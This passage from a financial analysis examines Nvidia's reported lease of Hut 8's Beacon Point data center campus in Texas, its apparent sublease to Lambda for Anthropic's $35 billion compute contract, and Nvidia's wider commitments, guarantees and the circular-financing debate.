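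An AI lab could perhaps have signed too, although Kress said in August that the labs still lacked the financing to secure such sites independently. The December lease that Hut 8 signed directly with an AI developer shows that a lab can get a lease worth a little over a third of Beacon Point's base rent. But a lab might not be able to lease the whole campus before the power is connected, or get debt as cheap as Beacon Point's.

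A neocloud could have signed the lease with a financially strong company backing it, as Fluidstack did at River Bend. It would have needed credit, which Nvidia could have supplied in several ways.

### Why a lease and not another kind of support

Nvidia uses most of the alternatives already.

| Form of support | Nvidia's commitment | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lease for a third party | Full rent and running costs for about 15 years ($20 billion of rent) | The space, whoever ends up using it |
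| Guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio | Part of the rent and power payments if the tenant defaults, up to $105 billion | A site reserved for Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions |
| Agreement to buy a neocloud's capacity | Payment for capacity the neocloud does not sell to others, typically for six years ($36 billion) | Equipment sales and, in some cases, a share of the neocloud's revenue |
| Shares in frontier AI labs | Nearly $50 billion invested | A stake in the labs' growth |

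A guarantee is the closest substitute for signing the lease, and in several respects it is better for the company giving it. The Ohio guarantees secure exclusivity. They also have a cap, shrink as OpenAI pays its rent, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. A lease has none of these limits unless Nvidia negotiates them with its subtenant.

A lease lets Nvidia take the site before choosing a customer, whereas a guarantee requires a tenant first. In May, Hut 8 had a campus with a signed grid connection, while the Lambda contract only became public months later. Nvidia's filing compares its work on sites to its supply chain, where it secures critical inputs once it can see enough demand. Renting a campus early and passing it on later is much like ordering memory chips before customers place their orders. This explanation would be weaker if Nvidia already had Lambda lined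 up in May, but nobody has reported that.

Signing the lease also protects Nvidia better than a guarantee would if its chosen cloud company fails. A guarantor must pay the rent but has no automatic right to the building. A tenant that has subleased the space can usually take it back and bring in another company, without the landlord having to arrange a new lease. Nvidia would lose that right if it fully reassigned the leases, but Hut 8's bondholders relied on the tenant's AA- rating when they lent, and would be unlikely to release Nvidia without an equally strong replacement.

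A loan to Hut 8 would have required billions of dollars upfront, whereas a tenant pays rent only once it has space. The loan would have earned Nvidia interest but given it no right to the campus. Kress also wanted to keep Nvidia out of lending. "We're not making loans," she said of the agreements with neoclouds, in which outside lenders provide the money. Those agreements wouldn't have suited this project, because a promise lasting about six years is too short to back bonds that Hut 8's subsidiary will be repaying until 2042.

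Buying shares in a neocloud gives it cash, but doesn't make it a tenant rated AA-. Nvidia had already invested in Lambda, for example, and Lambda still reportedly ended up in a building that Nvidia had rented. An investment from Nvidia also wouldn't normally stop a neocloud from buying other companies' chips.

### The price of being a tenant

Kress told investors in August that "we don't own a cloud ourselves" and called Nvidia a "neutral partner" to every neocloud. Neutrality is harder to maintain for a company that decides who gets powered buildings. A neocloud that wants a site in Texas may now have to bid against its own chip supplier, which has far better credit. If it loses, a competitor may get the space. Hyperscalers could have the same complaint, since Nvidia expects them to find their own sites in the market where it is renting. No customer has publicly objected. Nvidia would limit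 the damage by passing the space on quickly and not running a cloud service there.

The lease is long for a company whose products change every year. Nvidia argues that the site will outlast the chips, which is convincing for the land and the grid connection but less so for the inside of the building. A redesign of Beacon Point raised its planned capacity by more than half, but that was before the building was finished, when changes were still fairly cheap. If racks in 2033 need a different layout or cooling system, someone will have to refit a working data center, and under a triple-net lease the landlord has little reason to pay for it.

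Nvidia's leases extend far beyond its plans for its own business. Only about $1 billion of its $279 billion in supply commitments falls after January 2031, while the base lease terms run to about 2042 and 2043. New leaders will be responsible for the rent, since Huang resigned in November and Kress became interim chief executive while keeping her finance role. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, thought the company had shown that it could carry on without its founder but had not shown who would set its direction.

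## Who will use the computing power

When the Financial Times named Nvidia as the tenant in July 2026, it reported that the company might sublease the space to neoclouds that buy its chips. But Nvidia also rents data centers for its own use. In its accounts to 25 January 2026, republished by edgar.tools, Nvidia listed $22.7 billion of signed leases on premises it had not yet received. It described them as "primarily data center leases to support our research and development efforts". Based on that wording, Nvidia's own researchers might seem the most likely users of a new campus.

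This is a poor guide to Beacon Point because Hut 8 signed the first lease in May, so the January total could not have included either building. By late July, days after the second lease, Nvidia was separately listing $20 billion of leases for third parties, and it expected to reassign those leases. The "research" and "third party" descriptions therefore probably cover different leases.

Nvidia is unlikely to keep one building for its own research and use the other for a third party. The two Beacon Point leases come to $19.6 billion, so if only one were for a third party, Nvidia would need about $10 billion of similar leases elsewhere, with the same length and starting years, to reach the third-party total. Its own research is more plausible as a fallback, because a company that rents so much space for its researchers could probably use an empty hall, at least for a while.

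### The contract between Anthropic and Lambda

The likely user is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 August that Anthropic had agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion over six years for about 350 megawatts of capacity in Nueces County. Nvidia would hold the lease on the building, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8’s Texas AI Data*, which summarizes the Journal's account. Lambda is a neocloud, so the deal is the kind of arrangement the Financial Times had described a month earlier.

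Neither Anthropic nor Lambda had announced the contract, but Reuters and AFP each found a source who confirmed parts of it. Reuters' source confirmed the price and the Hut 8 site, in a story CNA published as *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). AFP's source confirmed the six-year term, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. The Journal's story also strengthens the case that Nvidia is the tenant, because the Journal was the second newspaper to identify it.

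Anthropic has not announced how it will divide the Texas capacity between developing new models and running Claude for customers, but its recent spending gives a rough idea. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If Texas followed the same split, about four fifths of the spending there would go to research and development. The building may therefore become a research site for Anthropic rather than Nvidia.

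### From the building to the user

Hut 8 supplies the land, building and power connection. Nvidia reportedly rents the space and lets Lambda use it. Lambda buys Nvidia's chips, installs them and sells the computing power to Anthropic, which uses it to build and run its models.

| Company | What it supplies | What it pays | What it owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 | Land, building and grid connection | Construction costs and bond payments, through a subsidiary | The campus |
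| Nvidia (reported tenant) | Space and chips to Lambda | Rent to Hut 8, about $527 million in the first year for one building | The right to use the buildings, plus shares in Lambda and Anthropic |
| Lambda | Computing power as a service | Nvidia, for the chips and for the space | The chips, probably with lenders holding a claim on them |
| Anthropic | AI models to its own customers | Lambda, about $5.8 billion a year on average | Its models, but none of the equipment |

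The amount Lambda pays Nvidia for the space is unknown. If it equals the rent Nvidia pays Hut 8, Nvidia makes its money only on the chips. If it is higher, Nvidia also profits from the scarcity of power, and if it is lower, Nvidia is giving a chip customer a discount. Nvidia also owes Hut 8 the running costs under a triple-net lease and presumably wants Lambda to cover them.

Lambda might also pay partly with a share of its revenue. Nvidia introduced a revenue-sharing program in July but paused it in late August over internal antitrust concerns, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026). The pause came about a week before the Lambda deal became public, so revenue sharing looks less likely, though the two companies may have settled their terms earlier.

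### Two conflicts in the reports

The Next Web also reported that Lambda holds the lease on the data center, while Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. This doesn't fit Hut 8's statements that one company rents the whole campus and has a credit rating of AA- or better, which rules out Lambda, a startup that borrows against its chips. The simplest explanation is that The Next Web was describing Lambda's sublease, or planned sublease, as the lease.

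Accounts also differ on how much capacity Anthropic will have. The Korean news report *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026) put it at 700 megawatts, which would be the whole campus. Most accounts give about half that, including Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026), which links to the Reuters story.

The price suggests that Anthropic's contract covers 350 megawatts rather than 700. Anthropic would pay about $16.7 million per megawatt a year at 350 megawatts, and $8.3 million at 700. It had just signed a similar six-year contract for $45 billion with Nscale, another cloud company that Nvidia has invested in. 정 gives the size of that site as 460 megawatts, or $16.3 million per megawatt a year. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, also put both deals at about $16 million per megawatt a year, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. For the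 700-megawatt figure to be right, Lambda would have had to charge about half the going rate. That figure probably came from adding Nvidia's two leases together.

### Why the service costs eleven times the rent

Anthropic's payments average $5.8 billion a year, while the first year's rent on a building of the same size is $527 million. The two prices cover very different things, because Hut 8 provides a building with power and cooling, and the tenant has to supply all the computing equipment.

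The chips are by far the largest cost. Nvidia's figure of $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt for Vera Rubin implies about $14 billion of Nvidia equipment for 352 megawatts. *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, points out that Lambda has to fund the chips and data centers first, while its customers can pay over several years. Interest is therefore a substantial cost as well.

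The table is a rough estimate of where $35 billion might go over six years. The interest rate and the electricity price are assumptions because Lambda hasn't published either for this site.

| Item | Six-year total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | $14.1 billion | 352 megawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt |
| Interest on the equipment | $4.8 billion | All borrowed at 9%, with equal yearly payments over six years |
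| Rent | $3.4 billion | Hut 8's rent, passed on with no markup |
| Electricity | $1.6 billion | 500 megawatts used constantly, at $60 per megawatt-hour |
| Everything else | About $11 billion | Staff, repairs, taxes, insurance, other equipment and profit |

Rent is about a tenth of what Anthropic pays, while the chips and their financing take more than half. The difference is partly because Lambda has to recover most of the cost of the chips within six years, by which time newer ones will probably have made them much less valuable. Hut 8 can spread the cost of the building over 15 years.

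The last line of the table is the least reliable. If Nvidia's $40 billion is for a gigawatt of utility capacity rather than IT capacity, the building would need $20 billion of Nvidia equipment, and the remainder would shrink from about $11 billion to $3 billion. The remainder would have to cover staff, repairs and taxes before Lambda made any profit, and any markup Nvidia adds to the rent would reduce it further. But Lambda would still own the chips after six years and could rent them out again.

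Another of Anthropic's deals suggests that the lower equipment figure is the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes $34.5 billion of debt that investors committed for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease. Scaled to 352 megawatts, that is about $12 billion. The comparison is rough because the chips are different and debt may not have covered their whole cost.

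### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public share offering on 26 October. Companies must disclose large obligations in such filings, which makes them better evidence than anonymous sources. Kahn reported that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, with Lambda among the suppliers, and that it owed much of this whether or not it used the capacity.

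Four large suppliers (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI) account for at least $389.9 billion of the total, which leaves roughly $85 billion for the others. This is consistent with press reports of contracts with Nscale and Lambda, which add up to $80 billion.

An amended version, filed on 2 November, shows that if Lambda fails to obtain the lease on its data center, Anthropic no longer owes $34.9 billion of what it promised Lambda, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter that compared the two versions. That sum is almost exactly the reported value of the Texas contract. Nvidia already has the lease from Hut 8, so the lease Lambda still needs is most likely its sublease from Nvidia.

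If that reading is correct, Nvidia and Lambda had not yet finalized their deal in early November, two months after newspapers reported it. Anthropic's $35 billion would then be a conditional commitment, and the cloud company Nvidia has lined up for one building may not have signed a sublease. Nvidia has a strong reason to complete the deal because it would sell the chips. It may be waiting for Lambda to raise the money to buy them, though nobody has reported this.

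Anthropic also warned that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing or credit support to buy chips, and that capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that support fell through. The warning is general, but it describes Lambda's position well.

The timing of the payments is consistent with the construction schedule. Anthropic put its conditional or terminable commitments at about $213.8 billion and expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Hut 8 plans to deliver the first hall at Beacon Point in the third quarter of 2027, so Lambda could hardly bill for much before then.

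The amended filing also helps explain why Anthropic wants the capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable power on multi-year contracts. It plans to replace some of this short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new sites open.

Nvidia's filings do not confirm the deal. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found that Anthropic names Nvidia but Nvidia does not name Anthropic. The omission is weak evidence against the deal, because large suppliers often leave out customers' names. The same comparison found that Alphabet described the other party to a $20 billion commitment only as "a private company".

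### Lambda's ties to Nvidia

Lambda buys its chips from Nvidia and has raised money from it. Nvidia took part in a $480 million funding round in February 2025. Nvidia's venture arm was among the backers of a round of more than $1.5 billion that November, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026). TWG Global, an investment company, led the November round.

Nvidia has also been Lambda's customer. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to rent back some of the chips it had sold to Lambda. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, describes Nvidia as an investor, a supplier and indirectly a source of demand for Lambda.

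Some of Lambda's customers have no such ties. It supplies Nvidia chips to the trading firm Hudson River Trading, as Dina notes, and Microsoft is due to lease others. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lambda borrowed about $1 billion in August 2026 to buy the chips for Microsoft. Lambda had earlier borrowed $917 million to buy more chips, using chips it already owned as collateral.

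The Texas contract is much larger. Lambda expected revenue of just over $1.5 billion for 2026, and Anthropic alone would pay it almost four times that each year. The Nvidia equipment for one building would cost $14 billion, about seven times what those two loans raised together. That is also close to Lambda's own valuation. In October, the company was raising up to $4 billion at a valuation of about $14.5 billion before the new money, in a round led by the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue. In August, it had been discussing raising up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more.

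now財經's *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元* reported that Lambda's backlog, the work customers have ordered but not yet received, grew from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. The Anthropic contract probably accounts for much of that rise, since its value equals the increase. About 70% of the backlog therefore seems to depend on one customer and, if the amended prospectus refers to the Texas site, on a lease that Lambda still had to secure. Lambda aims to sell shares to the public in 2027, the year the first halls are due.

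Even if Lambda put the entire $4 billion into chips for Texas, it would still have to borrow about $10 billion. The obvious way is to borrow against Anthropic's payments, much as Hut 8 borrowed against Nvidia's rent. Lenders might be wary of such a loan unless a stronger company backed it. In the deal for Google's chips that Epoch AI describes, the chipmaker Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion, and only $4.5 billion relied on Anthropic without Broadcom's backing. No one has reported a similar guarantee for Lambda's chips. If lenders asked for one, Nvidia would be a natural company to provide it.

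### The other half of the campus

Anthropic's 350 megawatts match the capacity of one of the two buildings at Beacon Point. No public report names a user for the other 352 megawatts as of early December 2026. The Energy Mag noted that Anthropic might eventually take more of the campus, but that the available reports did not establish this.

Anthropic will probably use the first building. The reported price is for Vera Rubin chips, which Nvidia is already shipping, and Nvidia plans to have newer ones on sale by the time the second building opens in 2028. This is an inference, since none of the parties has specified a building.

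The December lease that Hut 8 (2026) announced with an AI developer is for another site, where the power is already on, so it does not show who will use the computing power at Beacon Point. Hut 8 has no capacity left to lease there. According to secwatch.observer, Hut 8 also gave notice to remove about 200 megawatts of equipment belonging to its bitcoin-mining affiliate, so the AI developer is apparently taking over a mining site.

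Lambda does not appear to have sold that capacity by September. Its backlog had grown only by the value of the Anthropic contract, which leaves no room for a second deal of similar size. Another neocloud could take the building, or Lambda could find a second customer for it. Nvidia could also use some of the building for research, although its accounts suggest that it plans to pass both leases on to other companies.

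The lack of a user for the second building is not yet a sign of weak demand. The Anthropic contract became public about a year before the first hall was due. On the same timetable, the second building's user would become public around the spring of 2027.

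## Nvidia's other long-term commitments and how they are reported

If Nvidia is the tenant at Beacon Point, the two leases are a small part of what it has promised to pay. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July, Nvidia (2026) listed $422 billion of future payments, along with guarantees of up to $108.5 billion. About two thirds of the $422 billion is for memory, other parts and manufacturing capacity.

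Each row of the table covers one kind of commitment. The January lease figure comes from edgar.tools' *Leases*, a copy of the lease note in Nvidia's annual report. The October supply figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's November results. Dashes mark missing figures, not zeros.

| Promise | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
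|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply purchases | – | $119 billion | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced, mainly for Nvidia's own use | $22.7 billion | – | $25 billion | – |
| Leases not yet commenced, for third parties | – | – | $20 billion | – |
| Cloud service agreements for Nvidia's own research | – | – | $29 billion | – |
| Agreements to buy neoclouds' unsold capacity | – | – | $36 billion | – |
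| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | – | $3.5 billion | – |
| Guarantees for OpenAI in Ohio | None | None | $105 billion (signed in August) | – |
| Investments promised in other companies | – | – | $25 billion | – |
| Shares already held in other companies | $40 billion | – | $99 billion | – |

The $422 billion also includes $8 billion of capital expenditure. It excludes the shares in the last row, which Nvidia already owns.

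### What each promise requires

The supply agreements commit Nvidia to buying parts and factory capacity, in return for goods it can sell. At its gross margin of about 75%, it sells them for roughly four times what they cost. Some agreements let it cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, though changes may cost extra. When it can't sell what it has ordered, it records a loss. In the quarter to April 2025, US export rules led to a $4.5 billion charge on chips meant for China.

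Nvidia's July supply commitments of $279 billion look less extreme when spread over time. About $267 billion falls due in the ten quarters to January 2029, an average of $27 billion a quarter. Nvidia's cost of revenue was $24 billion in the July quarter and about $29 billion in the October quarter. It could therefore use what it had committed to buy by July without growing much further, although cost of revenue also includes items such as shipping and warranties. It probably needs more growth to use the $111 billion of commitments it added by October.

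The leases for its own use run for up to twenty years and cover space where Nvidia will design and test its products. Nvidia rents computing power under the cloud service agreements to develop its open AI models and self-driving software. Both are costs of its own research that no customer is due to repay.

Leases make up only 11% of the $422 billion in commitments, but they last far longer than most of the others. They account for $37 billion of the $48 billion due after January 2031.

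Nvidia has promised to invest $25 billion in AI labs, companies that finance infrastructure and other private businesses. It expects to pay $18 billion of this by January 2027, if certain conditions are met, and will receive shares in return. Its existing holdings grew from $40 billion to $99 billion in six months. It bought $42 billion of shares and sold $7 billion, and the rest of the increase came from gains of about $24 billion.

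Under the smaller set of guarantees, Nvidia could have to pay up to $3.5 billion if neoclouds default on their data center leases. Its exposure falls as the neoclouds pay their landlords over five to seven years, and the neoclouds have put $712 million in escrow as partial protection. Nvidia records these guarantees at their estimated market value, which it describes as "not significant", so the recorded value can be far below the maximum loss.

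### Paying for capacity that neoclouds cannot sell

The $36 billion of capacity agreements falls under a business model that Nvidia introduced with selected neoclouds in the quarter to July. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to pay for the computing capacity, typically for six years. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as customers use the capacity or Nvidia uses it for research.

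Suppose Nvidia has promised $100 million a year for part of a neocloud's capacity. If a customer offers $130 million, the neocloud can sell to that customer instead. Nvidia then pays nothing and, if certain criteria are met, receives a share of the $130 million. If no customer appears, Nvidia pays the $100 million and has to use or resell the capacity. In effect, the neocloud holds an option to sell to Nvidia at a fixed price.

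The $36 billion is therefore close to a worst case, in which the neoclouds find no other customers and Nvidia has no use of its own for the capacity. Payments could begin in fiscal 2028 (the year ending in January 2028) at $6 billion and peak at $8 billion the following year.

Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* quotes Kress as saying that, in return, Nvidia earns revenue on "the upfront infrastructure sale" and may later receive a share of the neocloud's revenue. Nvidia books the equipment sale at the start, but the risk that nobody wants the capacity lasts for years.

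Nvidia had signed the $36 billion of agreements by July, so its reported pause in revenue sharing in late August probably affects only new agreements. Competition regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked Nvidia for information, including about how it allocates supply and its agreements with customers and partners.

Signing a lease for a third party's use gives Nvidia less protection than its agreements with neoclouds do. If a neocloud finds its own customer for the capacity, Nvidia no longer has to buy that capacity. At Beacon Point, the tenant owes Hut 8 rent even when the building is full, and has to recover the money from whoever is using it.

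### What the published totals include

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* uses a total that matches the July report:

$366 billion (Nvidia's own commitments) + $56 billion (commitments to help customers) + $108.5 billion (guarantees) = $530.5 billion

The total is correct, but it is wrongly labelled as guarantees, which make up only about a fifth of it. The headline also overstates the increase in supply commitments over one quarter, giving nearly $250 billion when the actual figure was $160 billion. The total also combines figures from different dates, because Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees in August and the other figures are for 26 July.

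Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. That is $10 billion more than the July total, but the two totals can't cover the same things, because supply commitments alone had grown by $111 billion. If nothing else had changed since July, the full sum would have been about $641 billion, or $533 billion without the guarantees. The $540 billion therefore most likely excludes the guarantees. On the same assumption, supply commitments plus every form of customer support, including guarantees, would come to about $555 billion, a slightly worse fit.

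A third total, $581 billion, matches neither quarter's figures and is not much use without a breakdown. It is about $50 billion more than the sum of everything in the July report and $60 billion less than that sum updated with October's supply figure.

Even a correct total is a poor measure of what Nvidia might lose, because supply purchases bring in goods to sell, Nvidia may never have to pay on a guarantee, and a subtenant's rent can offset a lease. A more useful breakdown separates the $366 billion that Nvidia expects to spend on its own business from the $164.5 billion whose eventual cost depends on its customers. Beacon Point's base rent would be about 12% of the second amount. Critics who use the larger totals to argue that Nvidia is propping up demand are mostly counting memory and factory capacity.

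In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large investors, who aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. This would be the investors' money, separate from Nvidia's commitments above, and the agreements may never become final. Nvidia may choose to support the value of some of the projects, but it has not yet committed to any amount.

### Finding Beacon Point in the accounts

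The $20 billion of leases for third parties fits Beacon Point in amount, length and starting years, though Nvidia does not name the campus. Nvidia also breaks the total down by year, which allows a closer check. The estimates below assume that rent starts on 1 October 2027 for the first building and 1 June 2028 for the second.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Leases for third parties | Estimated rent at Beacon Point |
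|---|---|---|
| 2028 | None, after rounding | $0.2 billion |
| 2029 | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2030 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2031 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2032 and later | $17 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $19.6 billion |

The match is close, and rounding or slightly later start dates could explain the gap in the later years. But the yearly pattern is weak evidence, because any 15-year leases of this size starting at about the same time would look similar. The total is better evidence. If this row includes both Beacon Point leases, at most about $0.9 billion of it could be rent on other sites, even allowing for rounding, so almost all of it is for Beacon Point. The alternative is that Nvidia rented one or more other campuses for nearly the same amount, over the same length of time, starting in the same two years, which is possible but seems unlikely.

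### How a lease reaches the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the premises available. Until then the tenant cannot use the premises, so it describes the future payments in the notes to its accounts. This is why $45 billion of signed leases appeared only in Nvidia's notes in July.

When a landlord hands over a building, the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the fixed rent, and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. Rent for optional renewal periods counts only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew, so the liability would probably exclude the $30.6 billion of optional rent at Beacon Point.

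Nvidia discounts its existing leases at an average of 4.69%. At that rate, the liability for one building would be:

$527 million × [1 − (1.03 / 1.0469)^15] / (0.0469 − 0.03) = about $6.8 billion

The two buildings together would add about $13.5 billion to Nvidia's lease liability. The same rent is worth about $12 billion when discounted at the higher interest rate on Hut 8's bonds. Nvidia's liability for all the leases that had already started was $5.5 billion in July, so the first building alone would more than double it. The liability may appear in stages if Hut 8 hands over the halls one at a time.

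This process has already happened on a smaller scale. In the first half of the fiscal year, Nvidia added $2.8 billion of lease assets to its balance sheet as it took over new premises.

The effect on profit depends on how Nvidia classifies the lease. Under an operating lease, the usual kind for Nvidia, it would record the same cost every year, about $653 million for each building, although it pays only $527 million in the first year. But if the present value of the rent covers nearly all of the building's value, Nvidia must treat the lease as a finance lease and record more of the cost in the early years. This could happen at Beacon Point, where the rent is worth more than the roughly $4.5 billion that the first building seems to cost.

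What happens next depends on whether Nvidia assigns the lease to another company, as it expects to, or keeps it and subleases the space.

| What Nvidia does with the lease | On its balance sheet | In its profit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the building itself | Asset and liability | Rent cost |
| Subleases the building | Asset and liability, which usually both stay | Rent cost, and the subtenant's rent as income |
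| Assigns the lease, and Hut 8 releases it | Nothing | Nothing further |
| Assigns the lease but must pay if the new tenant defaults | A guarantee, at its estimated value | Any loss on the guarantee |

If Nvidia subleased the building to Lambda, it would still report its full liability to Hut 8, even if Lambda reimbursed every dollar. The balance sheet would then overstate Nvidia's likely cost, though perhaps not by much. A sublease lasting only as long as Lambda's six-year contract with Anthropic would cover about $3.4 billion of the $9.8 billion Nvidia owes on the building.

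If Nvidia assigns the lease before handover, the liability may never appear on its balance sheet. Nvidia warns that delays in assigning its leases could leave it paying rent for longer than it expects. A jump of several billion dollars in its lease liabilities in late 2027 or early 2028 would suggest that it still held the lease when the building opened.

### The Ohio guarantees

Nvidia's largest promise to support a customer is for a site about six times the size of Beacon Point. SB Energy is developing the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, where an affiliate of OpenAI is due to rent about 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity under 20-year leases. The landlord agreed to sign only if Nvidia guaranteed part of the payments. Nvidia gave the guarantee in August 2026 and published the form of the contract with many terms blacked out.

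The contract is a residual value guaranty, which is a promise to cover the shortfall, up to a cap, if an asset proves to be worth less than an agreed amount. Here the agreed amount is based on the costs of the data center, its power supply and the grid upgrades it needs. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* accurately describes the $105 billion as a limit on what Nvidia could owe under all the related guaranties together.

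The guaranties generally take effect only when the leases start. Nvidia expects the first of nine phases to open in fiscal 2029. Its exposure will grow as more phases open and shrink as OpenAI pays, so it may never reach the full $105 billion. Nvidia does not have to cover a loss until the landlord has made the building ready for service, which leaves much of the construction risk with SB Energy. The contract defines a payment for ending the deal before that point, but the amount is redacted.

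A guaranty is triggered only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up a missed rent payment within the time allowed. The landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. Nvidia may pay on the tenant's behalf before then, but it doesn't have to.

Once the landlord gives notice, Nvidia has a period to check the claim, during which it pays certain costs. It can then choose to:

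- take over the lease, or name another company to do so
- have the landlord look for a new tenant
- have the landlord put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- delay the decision for up to a year while paying certain costs.

In Ohio, Nvidia could take over the lease only after OpenAI had failed to pay, and it would have other options. If it took over the lease, it would be responsible for the rent but wouldn't have to pay the landlord for a loss. Nvidia has reportedly been responsible for the rent at Beacon Point from the start.

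Several other terms limit what Nvidia might pay. The landlord has to use the tenant's security deposit and certain reserves before asking Nvidia to cover running costs. It must also try to recover money from the tenant's insurance and parent company, and whatever it recovers reduces Nvidia's cap. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise would be worth much less if OpenAI were insolvent.

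Each guaranty ends after 20 years at the latest. It ends sooner if the tenant or its parent reaches a specified credit rating, or provides a letter of credit or similar security from a highly rated institution. It also ends if a replacement tenant has a high enough credit rating, if the tenant ends the lease under its terms, or once Nvidia has paid what it owes. Nvidia redacted the required rating and three other conditions that would end the guaranty.

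Nvidia's exclusivity at the site lasts at least 20 years from the start of the lease. If OpenAI's credit improves quickly, Nvidia might keep this exclusivity long after its risk has ended, although the terms that follow the exclusivity clause are redacted.

The cap works out to $24.7 million per megawatt of IT capacity, compared with $27.8 million of base rent at Beacon Point. The tenant will owe more than the cap covers. At Hut 8's starting rent and yearly increases, 20 years of rent on 4.25 gigawatts would come to about $171 billion, excluding electricity. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site, which would raise the cap by about $94 billion on the same terms.

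### Whether Nvidia can pay

The first year's rent on both Beacon Point buildings is about $1.05 billion. That is less than two days' profit for Nvidia, based on its net income of $59.7 billion in the quarter to July. That income included gains from rising share prices, $7.8 billion before tax, but excluding them would hardly change the comparison.

In the October quarter, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. Either amount would have covered all $19.6 billion of base rent.

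Nvidia's other commitments are much larger. It expected to pay $120 billion between late July 2026 and January 2027, mostly for supplies and new investments. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the first of those two quarters, and secwatch.observer gives a forecast of $130 billion for the second, which would bring the total to about $246 billion. That should cover the payments, because Nvidia's operating expenses are small compared with its sales.

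However, Nvidia has been spending its cash about as fast as it earns it. In the first half of the fiscal year, its operations generated $74 billion. It spent $88 billion on buybacks, dividends and shares in other companies, and raised $25 billion by selling bonds. At the end of July it had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities. Most of this spending was optional, and Nvidia doesn't have to make the further $227 billion of buybacks its board has authorized.

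If Nvidia somehow had to pay the whole $105 billion in Ohio, it would need about eight and a half months of operating cash flow at the first-half rate. Nvidia could manage Beacon Point's rent even if its profits were much lower. It earned $26.4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and the two buildings' fifteenth-year rent of $1.59 billion would equal less than six days of profit at that rate.

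## The argument over whether Nvidia finances demand for its own chips

Nvidia can afford the rent at Beacon Point, but critics argue that through such deals it uses its money and credit to create some of the demand that it then reports to investors as sales.

Vendor financing, in which a seller gives customers credit or other financial support to buy its goods, is common. Car makers lend money to car buyers, for example, and this isn't taken as a sign that people don't want cars. Critics of Nvidia prefer the term circular financing, for an arrangement in which a supplier's money or credit supports customers who spend it on that supplier's products. They say these customers would have bought fewer chips without the help, so Nvidia's sales make the demand for AI look stronger than it is. But a deal can be circular even if the customer would have bought just as many chips without the help.

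### How well Beacon Point fits the charge

If Nvidia is the tenant, its promise to pay rent allowed a Hut 8 subsidiary to borrow $4.25 billion for the first building. Lambda, which Nvidia partly owns, will reportedly fill that building with chips. The Nvidia equipment would cost about $14 billion, which Nvidia would record as revenue.

박 applied the accusation to the campus on the day the Financial Times story spread, citing the newspaper's view that Nvidia was helping customers build while raising demand for its own chips. 钟 goes further, arguing that Nvidia inflates demand through leases and investments, then uses that demand to persuade investors to lend more cheaply. As evidence, 钟 points out that Hut 8's bonds pay only about one percentage point more than Nvidia's own 30-year debt. That small gap suggests that Nvidia's credit helped Hut 8 borrow, but not that the demand is artificial,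 because lenders would have accepted the same rent from an equally strong tenant with no chips to sell.

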